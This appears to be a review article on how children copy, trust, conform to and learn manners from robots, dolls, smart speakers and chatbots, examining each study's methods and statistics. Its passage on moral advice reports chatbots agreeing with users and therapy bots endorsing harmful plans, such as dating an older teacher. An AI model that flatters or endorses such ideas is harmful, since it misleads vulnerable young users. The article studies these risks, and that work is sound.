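Children of this age probably copy robots somewhat less than they copy people. Schleihauf's design made a difference hard to detect, and toddlers also copy robots less. The robot in that study still had a large effect. After watching it, 91 per cent of children used the lever or button, compared with 27 per cent of those who had watched nobody.

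### Infants and toddlers

*Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of children aged 2 to 35 months. The studies used 16 different robots, mostly in laboratories, and each had between 6 and 230 participants. Researchers had programmed most of the robots in advance to perform particular actions, such as looking towards an object.

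The reviewers conclude that children this young can learn from robots in only some situations. Children often found robots easier to understand when the robots interacted with them and responded to what they did. A toy that answers a toddler's babbling therefore has an advantage over one that plays a recording.

Schleihauf's team describe an experiment in which two-year-olds watched a video of a robot trying and failing to do something with an object. Many then completed the action, although they had never seen it succeed. They did so more often if the robot's gaze had matched what it was doing, as a person's would. When the robot succeeded, its gaze made no difference. The children seem to have worked out what the robot was trying to do, rather than just repeating its movements.

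In *Can a robot teach me that?*, Sommer, Slaughter and colleagues (2021) directly compared robot and human demonstrators and found that children aged one to three imitated the robots less.

### Whom children believe

Children don't believe everyone equally. They choose whom to believe by cues such as past accuracy, which psychologists call selective trust. The usual experiment has three parts:

1. In the history trials, two informants name objects that the child already knows. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe.
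2. In the ask trials, the experimenter brings out an object the child has never seen and asks whom she would like to ask about it.
3. In the endorse trials, the informants give the new object different made-up names, and the experimenter asks the child what she thinks it is called.

Children who guess will side with the accurate informant about half the time, so researchers look for groups of children who do so more than half the time. Some studies leave out the ask trials.

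In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann and colleagues used this method with three- and five-year-olds. The children watched videos in which a humanoid Nao robot named familiar objects correctly and a woman named them incorrectly. The five-year-olds tended to accept the robot's names for new objects, while the three-year-olds showed no clear preference. The pattern was similar with Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, so a robot apparently doesn't need to look human for five-year-olds to trust it.

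The three-year-olds may have ignored the woman's mistakes, or they may have noticed them but still given her some credit for being human. Li and Yow tested this more directly in a Singapore study, *Younger, Not Older, Children Trust an Inaccurate Human Informant More Than an Inaccurate Robot Informant* (2024). Each child, aged three to five, saw one informant, either human or robot and either accurate or inaccurate. Children of all these ages trusted accurate robots about as much as accurate humans. The older children also distrusted inaccurate robots and humans about equally, but the younger ones trusted the inaccurate human more than the inaccurate robot. As children grow from three to five, they seem to give less weight to whether an informant is human and more to whether it has been right.

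These experiments test whether children trust what they are told about the names of objects, which they can check. A smart speaker can give consistently correct answers about dinosaurs, but a six-year-old will find it harder to check its advice on whether to tell on her brother. Her trust in its facts may or may not extend to its advice on how to behave.

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) looked at factual and social trust separately in *The Minds That Matter*, which reports three studies with 287 American children aged six to nine. In the first study, 95 children saw pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said that one could think, remember and make choices, another could feel happy, sad or love and knew "what's nice and what's mean", a third could feel hunger, pain and tiredness, and the fourth had none of these abilities. The children then rated each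 robot from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("a lot").

| What the experimenter said the robot could do | Similar to me | Want to be friends | Nice | Want to learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 1.96 | 2.26 | 2.32 | 2.25 |
| Feel emotions | 1.93 | 2.38 | 2.55 | 2.07 |
| Feel bodily sensations | 1.91 | 2.17 | 2.21 | 1.86 |
| None of these | 0.39 | 1.19 | 1.48 | 1.27 |

Children found a robot more appealing if it was described as having any kind of mind, and they rated the one with emotions the nicest. Those aged eight and older preferred to learn from the thinking robot over the one with bodily sensations. The descriptions didn't rule out that a thinking robot also had feelings, so a second study, with 96 children, spelled out what each robot couldn't do and checked that the children had understood.

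In the third study, children chose which robot to trust. On factual questions, they trusted the thinking robot over the one with emotions, but they did not show that preference when choosing whom to imitate in a social setting. They trusted the thinking robot over the one with bodily sensations in both cases. So children don't seem to treat a machine's intelligence as an equally good reason to trust it on every subject.

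The children rated identical-looking robots differently depending on how an adult described them. What a parent says about a talking toy, or what its maker prints on the box, could therefore influence how much a child trusts it. But these children were judging pictures, and a child who spends a week with a toy that keeps misunderstanding her might change her mind about it, however it was described.

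### What children think a chatbot is

Anthropomorphism is attributing thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that isn't human. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of under-18s using chatbots, published between 2022 and 2025. Twenty-eight used OpenAI's GPT models.

Many of the children treated the chatbot as a friend, teacher or playmate. When it went silent or failed, some explained that it was hungry, tired or scared, and others said it wasn't listening. Yet children could also know that it was a machine. A child might say that humans had programmed the chatbot and then ask it for its favourite colour. Jayathilake and Ma see this as a willing suspension of disbelief, in which children go along with the social illusion while remaining aware that the chatbot is a machine.

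In ten of the studies, the chatbot appeared as a character such as a penguin, an emu or a friendly tree. The reviewers conclude that conversation alone can be enough to make a chatbot seem human, whatever it looks like. They may be right, but several of these characters also had cartoon faces, voices or coordinated movements. To isolate the effect of conversation, researchers would have to compare such characters with a plain text window that gives the same replies.

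The review also proposes an age pattern. Children of all ages asked chatbots friendly questions and were polite to them. Children confided in chatbots and recognised their standard disclaimers about being an AI only from about age seven. Romantic attachment and deliberate abuse appeared only among adolescents, but both findings come from a single study, so they show little about whether younger children do the same. Twelve-year-olds appeared in 21 of the 35 studies, while children under six appeared in few. The age groups also used different chatbots for different purposes.

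Robot studies offer some evidence about the younger children. After showing their videos, Schleihauf and colleagues asked the five- and six-year-olds whether the demonstrator was alive. A third of those who watched the robot said yes, and 54.5 per cent said no. But only 62.5 per cent said the woman was alive, so some children had probably misunderstood the question or were thinking of the video. Baumann's team asked children what was inside a robot. Five-year-olds tended to choose gears over biological organs, and three-year-olds were less sure.

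Knowing that a robot is a machine doesn't stop a child from copying it. Only three of the 34 children in Schleihauf's robot group left out both useless actions on their first turn, so most of the children who said the robot wasn't alive must have copied at least one.

*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025) reports a storytelling study of 23 children aged five and six, an age group that the chatbot studies mostly miss. The study measured the children's brain activity and had a parent either present or absent. A sample this small can reveal large effects and suggest ideas for bigger studies, but it can't establish how common a belief is. If half of the 23 children said that a chatbot could think, the true figure among similar children could plausibly be from about 30 to 70 per cent.

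Links between beliefs and brain activity are even harder to establish. With 23 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The true correlation would have to be about 0.55 for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Comparing each child with and without her parent is more efficient, because children differ a lot from one another. But even a clear difference in brain activity wouldn't show whether a child believes the chatbot has a mind, since the same region can be active for several reasons.

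### From a robot's action to a rule for people

No published study appears to have shown children inferring a norm from a machine's action and then enforcing it on people. The puzzle-box experiments measured copying and the trust experiments measured belief, but neither tested whether children would object if someone else acted differently.

The closest test of whether children learn norms from machines is an experiment with 121 children aged three to six. The children saw either a person or a robot demonstrate an inefficient tool as the accepted one for a task. They were more likely to use the tool and teach the technique to somebody else if a person had demonstrated it. Some children also learned the technique from the robot and passed it on. Five- and six-year-olds chose the tool less often than younger children did. Passing on a technique goes further than copying it, but a child can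 show somebody a method without thinking that other methods are wrong.

Researchers could test this by modifying Schmidt's experiment with Max the puppet. One group of children would watch a robot do something arbitrary with a piece of bark, a second would watch a person do it, and a third would watch the robot do it by accident. Another child, instead of Max, would then handle the bark differently. It would also help to have another robot break the apparent rule, because a child who corrected the robot but not the other child might have learned only how robots are supposed to behave.

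## How a machine's stated opinion sways children's judgements

The robots in the copying experiments showed children what to do. A talking machine can also give an opinion, for example that teasing is fine, and a child who disagrees may change her answer to match. Psychologists call this conformity. They measure it by what the child says, so they can't tell whether she has changed her mind.

### Agreeing aloud and agreeing in private

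*Moral conformity in a digital world* explains a distinction that the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard drew in 1955. In informational conformity, a person isn't sure of the answer and treats other people's answers as evidence. In normative conformity, a person wants the group's approval and may say something they don't believe. A girl who agrees with her doll that teasing is OK may have come to believe it, or she may just be getting along with the doll. If she believes it, she is more likely to tease her little brother.

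Young children who agree with a group often do so only in public. In *Conformity to peer pressure in preschool children*, Haun and Tomasello (2011) put four-year-olds in groups of four. When the other three gave an obviously wrong answer, children often went along with it, but a follow-up study found that they had changed only what they said, not what they thought. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes a similar result by Corriveau and Harris. Children agreed with a group of adults who had picked the wrong line as the longest, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

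### Three robots called Snap, Crackle and Pop

The classic test of conformity is Solomon Asch's line task from 1951. Members of a group look at a line and say which of three others is the same length. All but one work for the experimenter, and on most turns they give the same wrong answer before the real participant speaks. Asch's participants followed the group on 32 per cent of those turns.

In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) replaced the group with three Nao robots, which sat at the table and answered first. The robots gave a wrong answer on 12 of the 18 turns (the critical trials) and the right answer on the other 6 (the neutral trials). After answering, a robot sometimes looked at the participant for a second and a half. Of the 60 adults, 20 did the task alone, 20 with three people and 20 with the robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, came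 from a primary school in the Plymouth area; 21 did the task alone and 22 with the robots.

Adults made more mistakes on the critical trials when three people gave wrong answers, but not when three robots did. Children did follow the robots. Their accuracy fell from 87 per cent alone to 75 per cent with the robots, according to Silicon Republic's *Children are more easily influenced by robots than humans, study finds*. That is one or two extra mistakes per child over 12 trials. Of the mistakes children made with the robots, 74 per cent matched the robots' answer. Two of the three lines were wrong, so random mistakes would have matched about half the time. The children did no worse on the neutral trials, so the robots weren't simply distracting them.

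The paper reports the effect in log-odds, which are easy to misread. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 87 per cent accuracy means odds of 6.7 and 75 per cent means odds of 3. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For the children on critical trials, the coefficient is −0.37, but its meaning depends on how the analysis coded the two groups, which the paper doesn't state:

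- If "alone" was 0 and "with robots" was 1, then −0.37 is the whole gap, and accuracy would fall from 87 to about 82 per cent.
- If the codes were −1 and +1, the groups are two units apart and the gap is −0.74. The odds of a correct answer would roughly halve, and accuracy would fall to about 76 per cent.

Only the second coding is consistent with the children's score of 75 per cent. For adults among other people, the paper gives a figure of −1.64. This is apparently a direct comparison with adults who were alone, and would mean that the odds fell to about a fifth. The robots therefore seem to have influenced the children much less than people influenced the adults.

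The published statistics match 34 mistakes in 252 answers from children alone and 65 in 264 from children with robots, if the analysis treated every answer as independent. But each child gave 12 of those answers, and a few suggestible children could have made many of the mistakes. If the analysis ignored this, the reported p-value of .002 is too low. With a hypothetical correlation of 0.2 among each child's answers, it would rise to about .08. The effect is probably real, because the extra mistakes appeared only when the robots were wrong, but its size is uncertain.

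Vollmer and colleagues did not include a group of children who did the task with other children, because it is hard to get several children to act convincingly. They acknowledge this limitation. In an interview for The Next Web's *Scientists just ‘proved’ that it’s easier to influence children with robots* (2018), Justine Cassell of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that robots may influence children less than other children do. Silicon Republic's headline therefore makes a claim the study didn't test. In an earlier experiment with Asch's task, 42 per cent of children aged six to eight went along with three classmates, but that figure seems to be a share of children rather than of answers, so we can't compare it with Vollmer's.

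Cassell also noted that Nao looks and sounds like a child, so it is unsurprising that adults ignored it. Other experiments leave it unclear whether adults resist robots in general. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) lists two studies in which adults conformed to robots and two in which they didn't.

The experimenter may have made the robots seem more authoritative. The children heard that they were taking an "eye test", and the experimenter called the robots by name and made eye contact with them, as with human participants. A child could reasonably have concluded that an adult took the robots' answers seriously. Vollmer and colleagues reply that the robots would still be exerting pressure, perhaps on behalf of whoever owns them. That is also true of toys at home, but it means the experiment can't separate the robots' influence from the adult's.

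Vollmer and colleagues call the children's conformity normative because the right answer was clear. But children got 13 per cent of answers wrong when they were alone, so some may have followed the robots because they were unsure. Asking for a private answer after each public one would have helped to show whether they did.

### A doll that approves of hitting

Misjudging a line is harmless, but Tony Belpaeme, one of the researchers, asked in the University of Plymouth's *Robots have power to significantly influence children's opinions* what would happen if robots suggested "what products to buy or what to think". Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested a situation closer to this in *My Doll Says It's OK*, with 40 American children aged 4 to 10 and My Friend Cayla, a talking doll sold in shops. A hidden researcher controlled what the doll said.

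Each child watched five short videos on a tablet and said whether the behaviour in each was "OK" or "not OK". Two showed moral offences, teasing and hitting another child. The other three showed breaches of convention, which were taking out a toy at snack time, standing during story time and wearing a costume to daycare. Twelve children then played noughts and crosses with the doll, and 14 played with an adult who acted silly and lost at least half the games. When these children answered the questions again, the doll or the adult first said that each behaviour was OK, but didn't argue if the child disagreed. Another 14 children answered twice without a partner.

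The researchers counted changes from "not OK" to "OK" and compared each group with the children who had no partner. The table gives the p-values, and those below .05 are statistically significant by the usual standard.

| Questions | Adult compared with no partner | Doll compared with no partner |
|---|---|---|
| All five | .004 | .048 |
| Three conventional | .012 | .142 |
| Two moral | .208 | .033 |

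The adult shifted children's answers about conventions, and the doll shifted their answers about teasing and hitting. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Turiel's theory.

The evidence for this contrast is weak. Williams and colleagues ran six tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. If none of the effects existed, six independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. Only the adult's overall effect meets the standard Bonferroni threshold, a p-value below .0083. The researchers also didn't compare the doll directly with the adult. Two effects of similar size can differ in significance, especially with 12 to 14 children in a group. The reported median change with the doll was a third of the conventional answers and none of the moral ones, which doesn't suggest that the doll was better at changing moral views.

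Some children may also have been testing the doll. When it called teasing OK, a child the paper calls Jamie stared at it and chose "not OK". After it gave the same answer to the next question, Jamie looked at it again, then chose "OK" for that question and the two after it. Jamie may have changed his or her mind, or wanted to see what the doll would do. Other children scolded the doll. Avery did so often and never agreed with it, yet later said it always told the truth.

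Thirty-one of the children did a second task. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked the child not to look in it, and left the room for up to five minutes. Some children waited alone. With the others, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to look once a minute, first hinting at a surprise and finally telling the child directly to open the box. Six of the 12 children with the adult opened it early, compared with two of the 19 who were with the doll or alone. Children with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children who were alone. One boy called the doll "very naughty" and moved the box away from it.

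This suggests that children are much less willing to break an adult's rule because a doll says so than to tap "OK" on a tablet. But only eight children did the box task with the doll, and a doll that could persuade one child in five would still fail with all eight about 17 per cent of the time.

### How children respond to other children's moral opinions

Williams and colleagues took their method from Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016), who tested 132 preschoolers with an average age of 3.8 years. The children judged moral offences, breaches of convention and the lengths of lines, on their own and after seeing two other children consistently give bad answers. They conformed on all three, but conformed most on conventions. Older children conformed less than younger ones on the moral questions and the lines, but not on conventions. The adult's influence in the doll study was similar, with a clear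 effect only on conventions.

Whether children treat morals and conventions differently may depend on where they grow up. In *When to swim with or against the tide?*, Kim (2018) showed 58 children aged four and five in Singapore a video of two children raising their hands to say that hitting, teasing or standing during story time was OK. The Singaporean children switched to "OK" on 19.8 per cent of moral trials and 15.9 per cent of conventional ones, but the difference wasn't reliable. Kim suggests that formal moral education in Singapore's preschools may lead children to distinguish less between the two kinds of rule.

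Kim tested whether these rates were above zero, but careless answering alone could produce that result, because careless children sometimes switch answers and a rate can't be negative. On about 10 per cent of moral trials, children became stricter after hearing that the behaviour was OK. Kim interprets this as resistance, but some of it could be noise. Williams's study handles this better because it included children who answered twice with no one trying to influence them.

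### When classmates are in the room

Children often use a toy or classroom robot with other children around. In *Who will you imitate?*, Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025) had 72 Italian pupils aged 9 to 14 play a miming game in groups of four, led by a Nao robot. The robot did two of the mimes strangely. For "hurray", it slowly raised one arm and spoke in a flat voice, and for "fly", it tilted like a glider instead of flapping. Pupils did these mimes in an unusual way on 21.5 per cent of trials before seeing the robot's version and on 43.8 per cent afterwards.

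In ten of the groups, one pupil usually moved first. The others copied the robot's odd mime 71 per cent of the time when the first pupil did, and 25 per cent of the time when the first pupil didn't. The others may have been following the first pupil, or some mimes may have been more fun for everyone to copy. In an earlier experiment by the same team, pupils rarely changed their strategy in a game on a robot's advice, and did so even less after it had made mistakes.

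These pupils were older than Vollmer's and had learned to program Nao at school, which may have made them less likely to follow its example. The game measured gestures, not opinions. Still, it suggests that a robot's influence on a group may depend on whether a confident child goes along with it, whereas a child alone with a talking toy has no classmate to follow instead.

### A robot that argues and a robot that asks

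In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary-school pupils solved a geometry problem with a Furhat robot, which has a face and can hold a conversation. After all the pupils had found evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one and, unlike Snap, Crackle, Pop and Cayla, argued for it. Three pupils accepted the robot's answer at once, another 11 gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

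This is informational influence, since the robot offered arguments about a problem with a right answer. The study had no group that debated a person or read the same arguments on paper, so we can't tell how much the robot itself contributed. It does suggest that teenagers who resist at first may still give in to a machine that keeps arguing, as a chatbot can.

A machine's question can also imply an opinion that its designers did not intend. If someone tells a robot to punch Sean and it asks which Sean, it seems willing to punch one of them. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested this with 58 American adults, who watched films of a humanoid robot in a laboratory. In one film, a person told the robot to knock over the computer, and it asked whether to knock over the one on the left or the one on the right. In the other, the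 person asked it to inspect the computer. Before and after watching, viewers rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers. Ratings rose by about one standard deviation more among those who saw the first film than among those who saw the second.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request might have caused this result, because viewers of the other film never heard anyone ask for anything to be damaged. Viewers might also have inferred that the computers didn't matter. Because viewers were judging what a robot may do in that laboratory, the result doesn't show that they had become more relaxed about people breaking things.

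If a girl tells a smart speaker to send her brother a nasty message and it asks "Which brother?", she may take the question as a sign that the message is fine. Jackson and Williams propose in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) that a robot should check whether each possible meaning of a request is morally acceptable before asking which one the speaker intended.

### Moral advice from chatbots

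Many children already ask chatbots what to do, but experiments on whether such advice changes moral judgements seem to have involved adults so far.

Adults don't appear to need good arguments to be swayed by a chatbot's moral advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed advice on a moral dilemma as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when they attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of a chatbot. They think people welcome any advice as an easy way out of a dilemma. Landes et al. (2026) argue that why people follow advice matters, because being convinced by a chatbot's reasons may help someone understand the issue better in a way that merely deferring to it may not.

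The effects can last for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were on a scale from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Among the 47 who returned, the average rating for acts they had judged harshly fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. The average for acts judged mildly, which came from 26 people, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

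The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift there anyway when people rate something twice. The neutral condition might not have revealed this drift, because it mixed high and low ratings, which could have drifted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. Their participants were 23 on average, and a seven-year-old might be easier to sway or might not follow the argument at all.

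*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) examines the advice that language models give but doesn't measure its effect on children. The researchers wrote 500 questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask, including 50 about moral reasoning, such as "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" They put the questions to 13 models, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, moral guidance and age suitability. Across all the questions, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31 when nothing indicated that a child was asking, and were above 3.8 when an instruction gave the child's age. A chatbot that isn't told a child's age may therefore answer a question about lying in a way that doesn't suit the child.

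Chatbots may also reinforce an opinion the child already has, because language models tend to agree with their users. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* tested ten therapy chatbots with simulated teenagers who proposed six bad ideas. The chatbots endorsed the ideas in 19 of 60 cases. All ten opposed trying cocaine and nine opposed taking a knife to school, but three supported dating an older teacher and nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. Asch's method would not detect this kind of influence, because it counts only people who abandon their own answer.

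## Politeness towards machines and politeness towards people

A machine can influence how a child speaks through what it rewards, even if it gives no opinion and sets no example. A smart speaker that plays a dinosaur song whenever a child shouts for it rewards the shouting each time. Inverse reports that many parents had asked Google's developers, "are kids learning to be bossy and demanding?" It also mentions Hunter Walk, an investor who blogged that Alexa might be ruining his child's manners.

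The worry is that children give voice assistants bare commands, that this becomes a habit because the commands always work, and that the habit then spreads to people. The first claim seems to be true. Motherly's *Amazon’s new Echo rewards kids for saying ‘please’ + ‘thank you’* quotes a BBC interview in which Simon Leggett of the research company ChildWise said that practically none of the children his company had talked to used "please" or "thank you" with their devices. The second claim is plausible. The third, which is the one that concerns parents, has the least evidence.

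### Praise for saying "please"

Amazon and Google both responded in 2018. In April, Amazon (2018) announced a feature called Magic Word, together with a children's version of its Echo Dot speaker. In an example from GeekWire, a child who says "Alexa, please tell me the capital of Nebraska" hears the answer, followed by "By the way, thanks for asking so nicely." Alexa still answers if the child leaves out "please."

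Google's version, Pretty Please, sounded stricter at first. In May, The Next Web (2018) reported that, with the option on, Google Assistant would not respond until the user said "please". By the November launch, Google was describing only rewards. Rincon (2018) wrote in *7 ways the Google Assistant can help you survive the holidays* that people who said "please" or "thank you" would often get a "delightful" response. The toy maker Mattel had planned a speaker, Aristotle, that let parents make "please" compulsory, but cancelled it before release.

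According to *Excuse Me, Robot*, by Williams, Grollman and colleagues, Amazon first developed a mode in which requests failed without "please". The company switched to praising polite requests after advisers warned that the requirement would probably backfire.

Praise doesn't solve the original problem, because a child who shouts still gets her song as quickly as one who asks nicely. The polite child also has to listen to a compliment, which may be charming at first but tiresome after many repetitions. A grandmother who holds back a biscuit until she hears "please", by contrast, makes politeness a condition of getting it. Neither Amazon nor Rincon offered evidence that praise from a smart speaker changes how children talk to anyone.

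Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues (2018), in *If You Ask Nicely*, studied how adults responded to a digital assistant that rebuked rudeness, prompted by media reports that children were using a commanding tone with real people. According to the University of Bremen's *Polite interaction with language assistants*, the assistant stopped carrying out requests if they were too rude. Tom Williams's team summarise the study as finding that people the assistant rebuked said "please" more often, but liked it less and thought it less entitled to politeness.

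These adults were probably just avoiding the rebuke. They changed their behaviour but came no closer to holding the norm and, if anything, moved away from it. Children might accept the rebuke more readily, since adults often correct them, but they might also learn that "please" is just a word they have to say to get what they want.

### "Please" in front of an order

Tom Williams's team object more fundamentally that a child who says "please" to a smart speaker may not be practising politeness at all. They cite research in which written requests with "please" at the start of a sentence were rated less polite, because a command usually follows. Requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence did better, but mainly because the word tends to appear there in sentences that are already polite, such as "Could you please bring me a coffee?" Linguists call this an indirect speech act because it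 is literally a question about whether the listener is able to bring coffee, but everyone understands it as a request.

The companies' examples support this. "Please tell me the capital of Nebraska" and "please set a timer for 5 minutes" are both orders with "please" added.

Adding "please" to a command is probably polite enough for a young child. It is one of the first courtesies parents prompt, and a grandmother who hears "Please play my song" from a six-year-old will probably be satisfied. But a teacher may find "Please give me that" rather curt from a ten-year-old.

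The team instead proposed changing the phrase that wakes the machine. People find it natural to follow "Hey Pepper" with an order, but "Excuse me, Pepper, bring me a coffee" sounds odd, so "Excuse me" might nudge them towards indirect requests such as "could you". The team tested this with 30 students at an American engineering university, who each gave four food orders to a Pepper robot in a pretend restaurant. Half had to begin every sentence with "Hey Pepper" and half with "Excuse me Pepper". The "Hey" group made an average of 2.33 indirect requests each, and the "Excuse me" group made 3.73.

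The evidence for an effect was weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.49, meaning the results were about two and a half times as likely if the wake phrase mattered as if it didn't. The spread of the scores suggests that most students ordered in the same style all four times. About 14 of the 15 in the "Excuse me" group seem to have used indirect requests throughout, compared with eight or nine in the "Hey" group, so the whole difference is due to the habits of five or six people. Students in both groups hardly used "please", and nobody measured how they spoke to a person afterwards.

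### Children's answers to a bossy robot

A machine's own manners could matter more than the rewards it gives if children copy those manners, as they copy unnecessary steps when shown how to open a puzzle box. Two Polish experiments tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall.

In *No, I Won't Do That*, Maj, Grzybowicz and Kopeć (2024) had children aged 8 to 12 watch a short classroom demonstration in which a researcher asked the robot Pepper to imitate a cat. In some sessions Pepper obeyed, and in others it refused but offered to imitate a dog. Each child then chose a message on a tablet to ask for another animal. "Can you show…" and "Please show…" counted as polite, and "Show…" and "You must show…" as commanding.

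After the robot refused a request, 33 per cent of children chose a command, compared with 17.2 per cent after it obeyed (p = .024). The robot had not given any commands itself, so the children weren't copying its words. They may have picked up its firmness, or decided that a robot that says no needs firmer handling. Maj and colleagues consider both explanations.

The p-value is probably too low, because the children watched in groups but the analysis treated each child as independent, and some groups may have been rowdier than others. If Tom Williams is right about "please", some of the children counted as polite were also giving orders.

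The robot's name made at least as much difference as its behaviour. Children chose a command 34.9 per cent of the time when the robot was called "Ada" and 16.3 per cent when it was called "Adam". This difference, too, could be due to chance variation between sessions. But if it is real, some children already had an idea of who can be bossed around before they met the robot, and they must have learned it from people.

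In the second experiment, the robot itself spoke either politely or in a commanding tone. Maj, Gołębicka and Siwińska (2025), in *How Children Learn from Robots*, tested 251 children aged 7 to 12. According to SWPS University, Pepper imitated some animals and then objected, in one of the two tones, when somebody tried to take its photo. The children had to respond to it. Those who had met the polite robot almost always answered politely, and most of those who had met the commanding one did too.

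Science in Poland's *Children treat robots politely regardless of communicative style, Polish researchers find* reports that 70 to 80 per cent of children used polite phrases, without separating the two groups. That figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the robot's tone made no difference. If the groups were the same size and "almost always" means 95 per cent of the other group, the share in the commanding group would have to be between 45 and 65 per cent to produce that overall figure.

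A bossy robot doesn't make most children bossy within a few minutes, but it may make some of them less polite. But in a summary of a talk, Maj himself (2024) wrote that children began to speak more politely when a robot gave orders.

Both experiments measured what children said to the robot, with adults in the room. A child who answers Pepper politely may be following a rule about robots or about how to behave in front of a researcher. Neither study observed how the children asked people for things at home.

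### Twenty-two children and the word "bungo"

The best-known study of whether children carry a machine's way of talking into conversations with people is *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used a made-up word because they wanted a linguistic routine, a fixed way of speaking that serves a social purpose, that no child could have learned elsewhere. They recruited 22 children aged 5 to 10 from 19 families. All the children had used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa before.

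Each child chatted with a cartoon robot or cactus on a tablet. A researcher elsewhere supplied the character's side of the conversation, which the app turned into a synthetic voice. Early on, the character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that the child could say "bungo" to remind it to speed up. After a few minutes, its speech dropped from 90 per cent of the normal rate to 20 per cent and stayed there until the child said the word. Fourteen children said it at the first opportunity, and the other eight needed one to three reminders.

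Then came four tests, in which nobody reminded the children of the word:

1. The child met the other cartoon character, which also slowed down from time to time.
2. The researcher left the room, and the parent, who was in on the plan, chatted with the child and now and then spoke very slowly.
3. The researcher came back to interview the child and asked three of the questions at the same crawling pace.
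4. Within about a day, the parent tried it again at home and emailed a description of what happened.

In the laboratory, three parents forgot to speak slowly or ran out of time, and two children have no result from home. The last column shows the plausible range for the true share among similar children (a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated here from the counts).

| Who spoke slowly | Children tested | Said "bungo" | Share | Plausible range |
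|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second cartoon character | 22 | 17 | 77% | 57–90% |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 19 | 13 | 68% | 46–85% |
| Researcher | 22 | 4 | 18% | 7–39% |
| Parent, at home | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |

The sample is too small to show whether children were more likely to say "bungo" to the second character, the parent in the laboratory or the parent at home. They were clearly less likely to say it to the researcher. Of the 13 children who had just said it to a parent, only two said it to her. Most of the others waited while she dragged out her question and then answered it, although some smirked, stared or gave their parent a knowing look.

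The children said the word flatly to the cartoon characters, as if pressing a button, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent were playful about it. One girl beamed, told her mother that she wasn't a robot, and then tried "Bungo?" to see what would happen. At home, parents called it an inside joke. One girl used it the next day on her mother in front of her father, and laughed because he had no idea what was going on.

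Six of the 19 children were puzzled or sceptical when a parent talked like a machine, and two got upset. One of them told her mother to stop turning into the robots, and when that failed she looked into the camera and asked, "Can someone help her?"

### What a nonsense word can and can't show about manners

The word "bungo" was new to the children, so they must have learned it from the machine. Hardly any other study in this field can rule out that a child had already learned the behaviour at home. The experiment therefore shows that a child can learn a word from a machine in a few minutes and use it with her mother the same afternoon, without anyone suggesting it. Many real courtesies, such as "please", are also single words.

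In other ways, saying "bungo" is quite unlike dropping "please".

The agent in Hiniker and colleagues' study taught the word openly and gave a reason for it. A child using a smart speaker finds out for herself, over hundreds of requests, that she may leave out "please". What she learns that way may be harder to notice and harder to keep separate from the rest of her speech. Hiniker and colleagues list this difference as a limitation of their study.

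Parents also haven't spent years telling children not to say "bungo", whereas a girl who barks an order at her grandmother breaks a rule she has heard every day. So rudeness should be less likely than a nonsense word to carry over from machines to people. The result with the researcher is consistent with this, because interrupting an unfamiliar adult does break a rule, and most of the children didn't do it.

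A mother who suddenly talks at a fifth of her normal speed, minutes after two cartoon characters did the same, is practically inviting her child to play the game. Parents don't give such a cue in everyday life, so the experiment may exaggerate transfer from machines to people. It may also miss some transfer, because children command a speaker when they want something, and they want things from people all day long.

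The researcher always came after the parent, so the children might have been tired of the word by then. They might also have thought jokes were inappropriate in the researcher's interview. Swapping the order for half of the children would have helped show whether order mattered.

The data are not enough to conclude that Alexa probably doesn't affect how children talk to people. An article from the University of Washington, where Hiniker works, answered that question with "Probably not", but Hiniker said in the same article that talking to agents might still subtly influence children's choice of words or their tone with other people. The low figure for the researcher is also less reassuring than it looks, because parents who worry about bossiness mostly worry about what happens at home, and children freely used the word they had learned from the machine with family.

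The way the children used the word is reassuring. A child who grins as she says "bungo" to her mother is making a joke that depends on knowing her mother isn't a machine.

### A separate way of talking to machines

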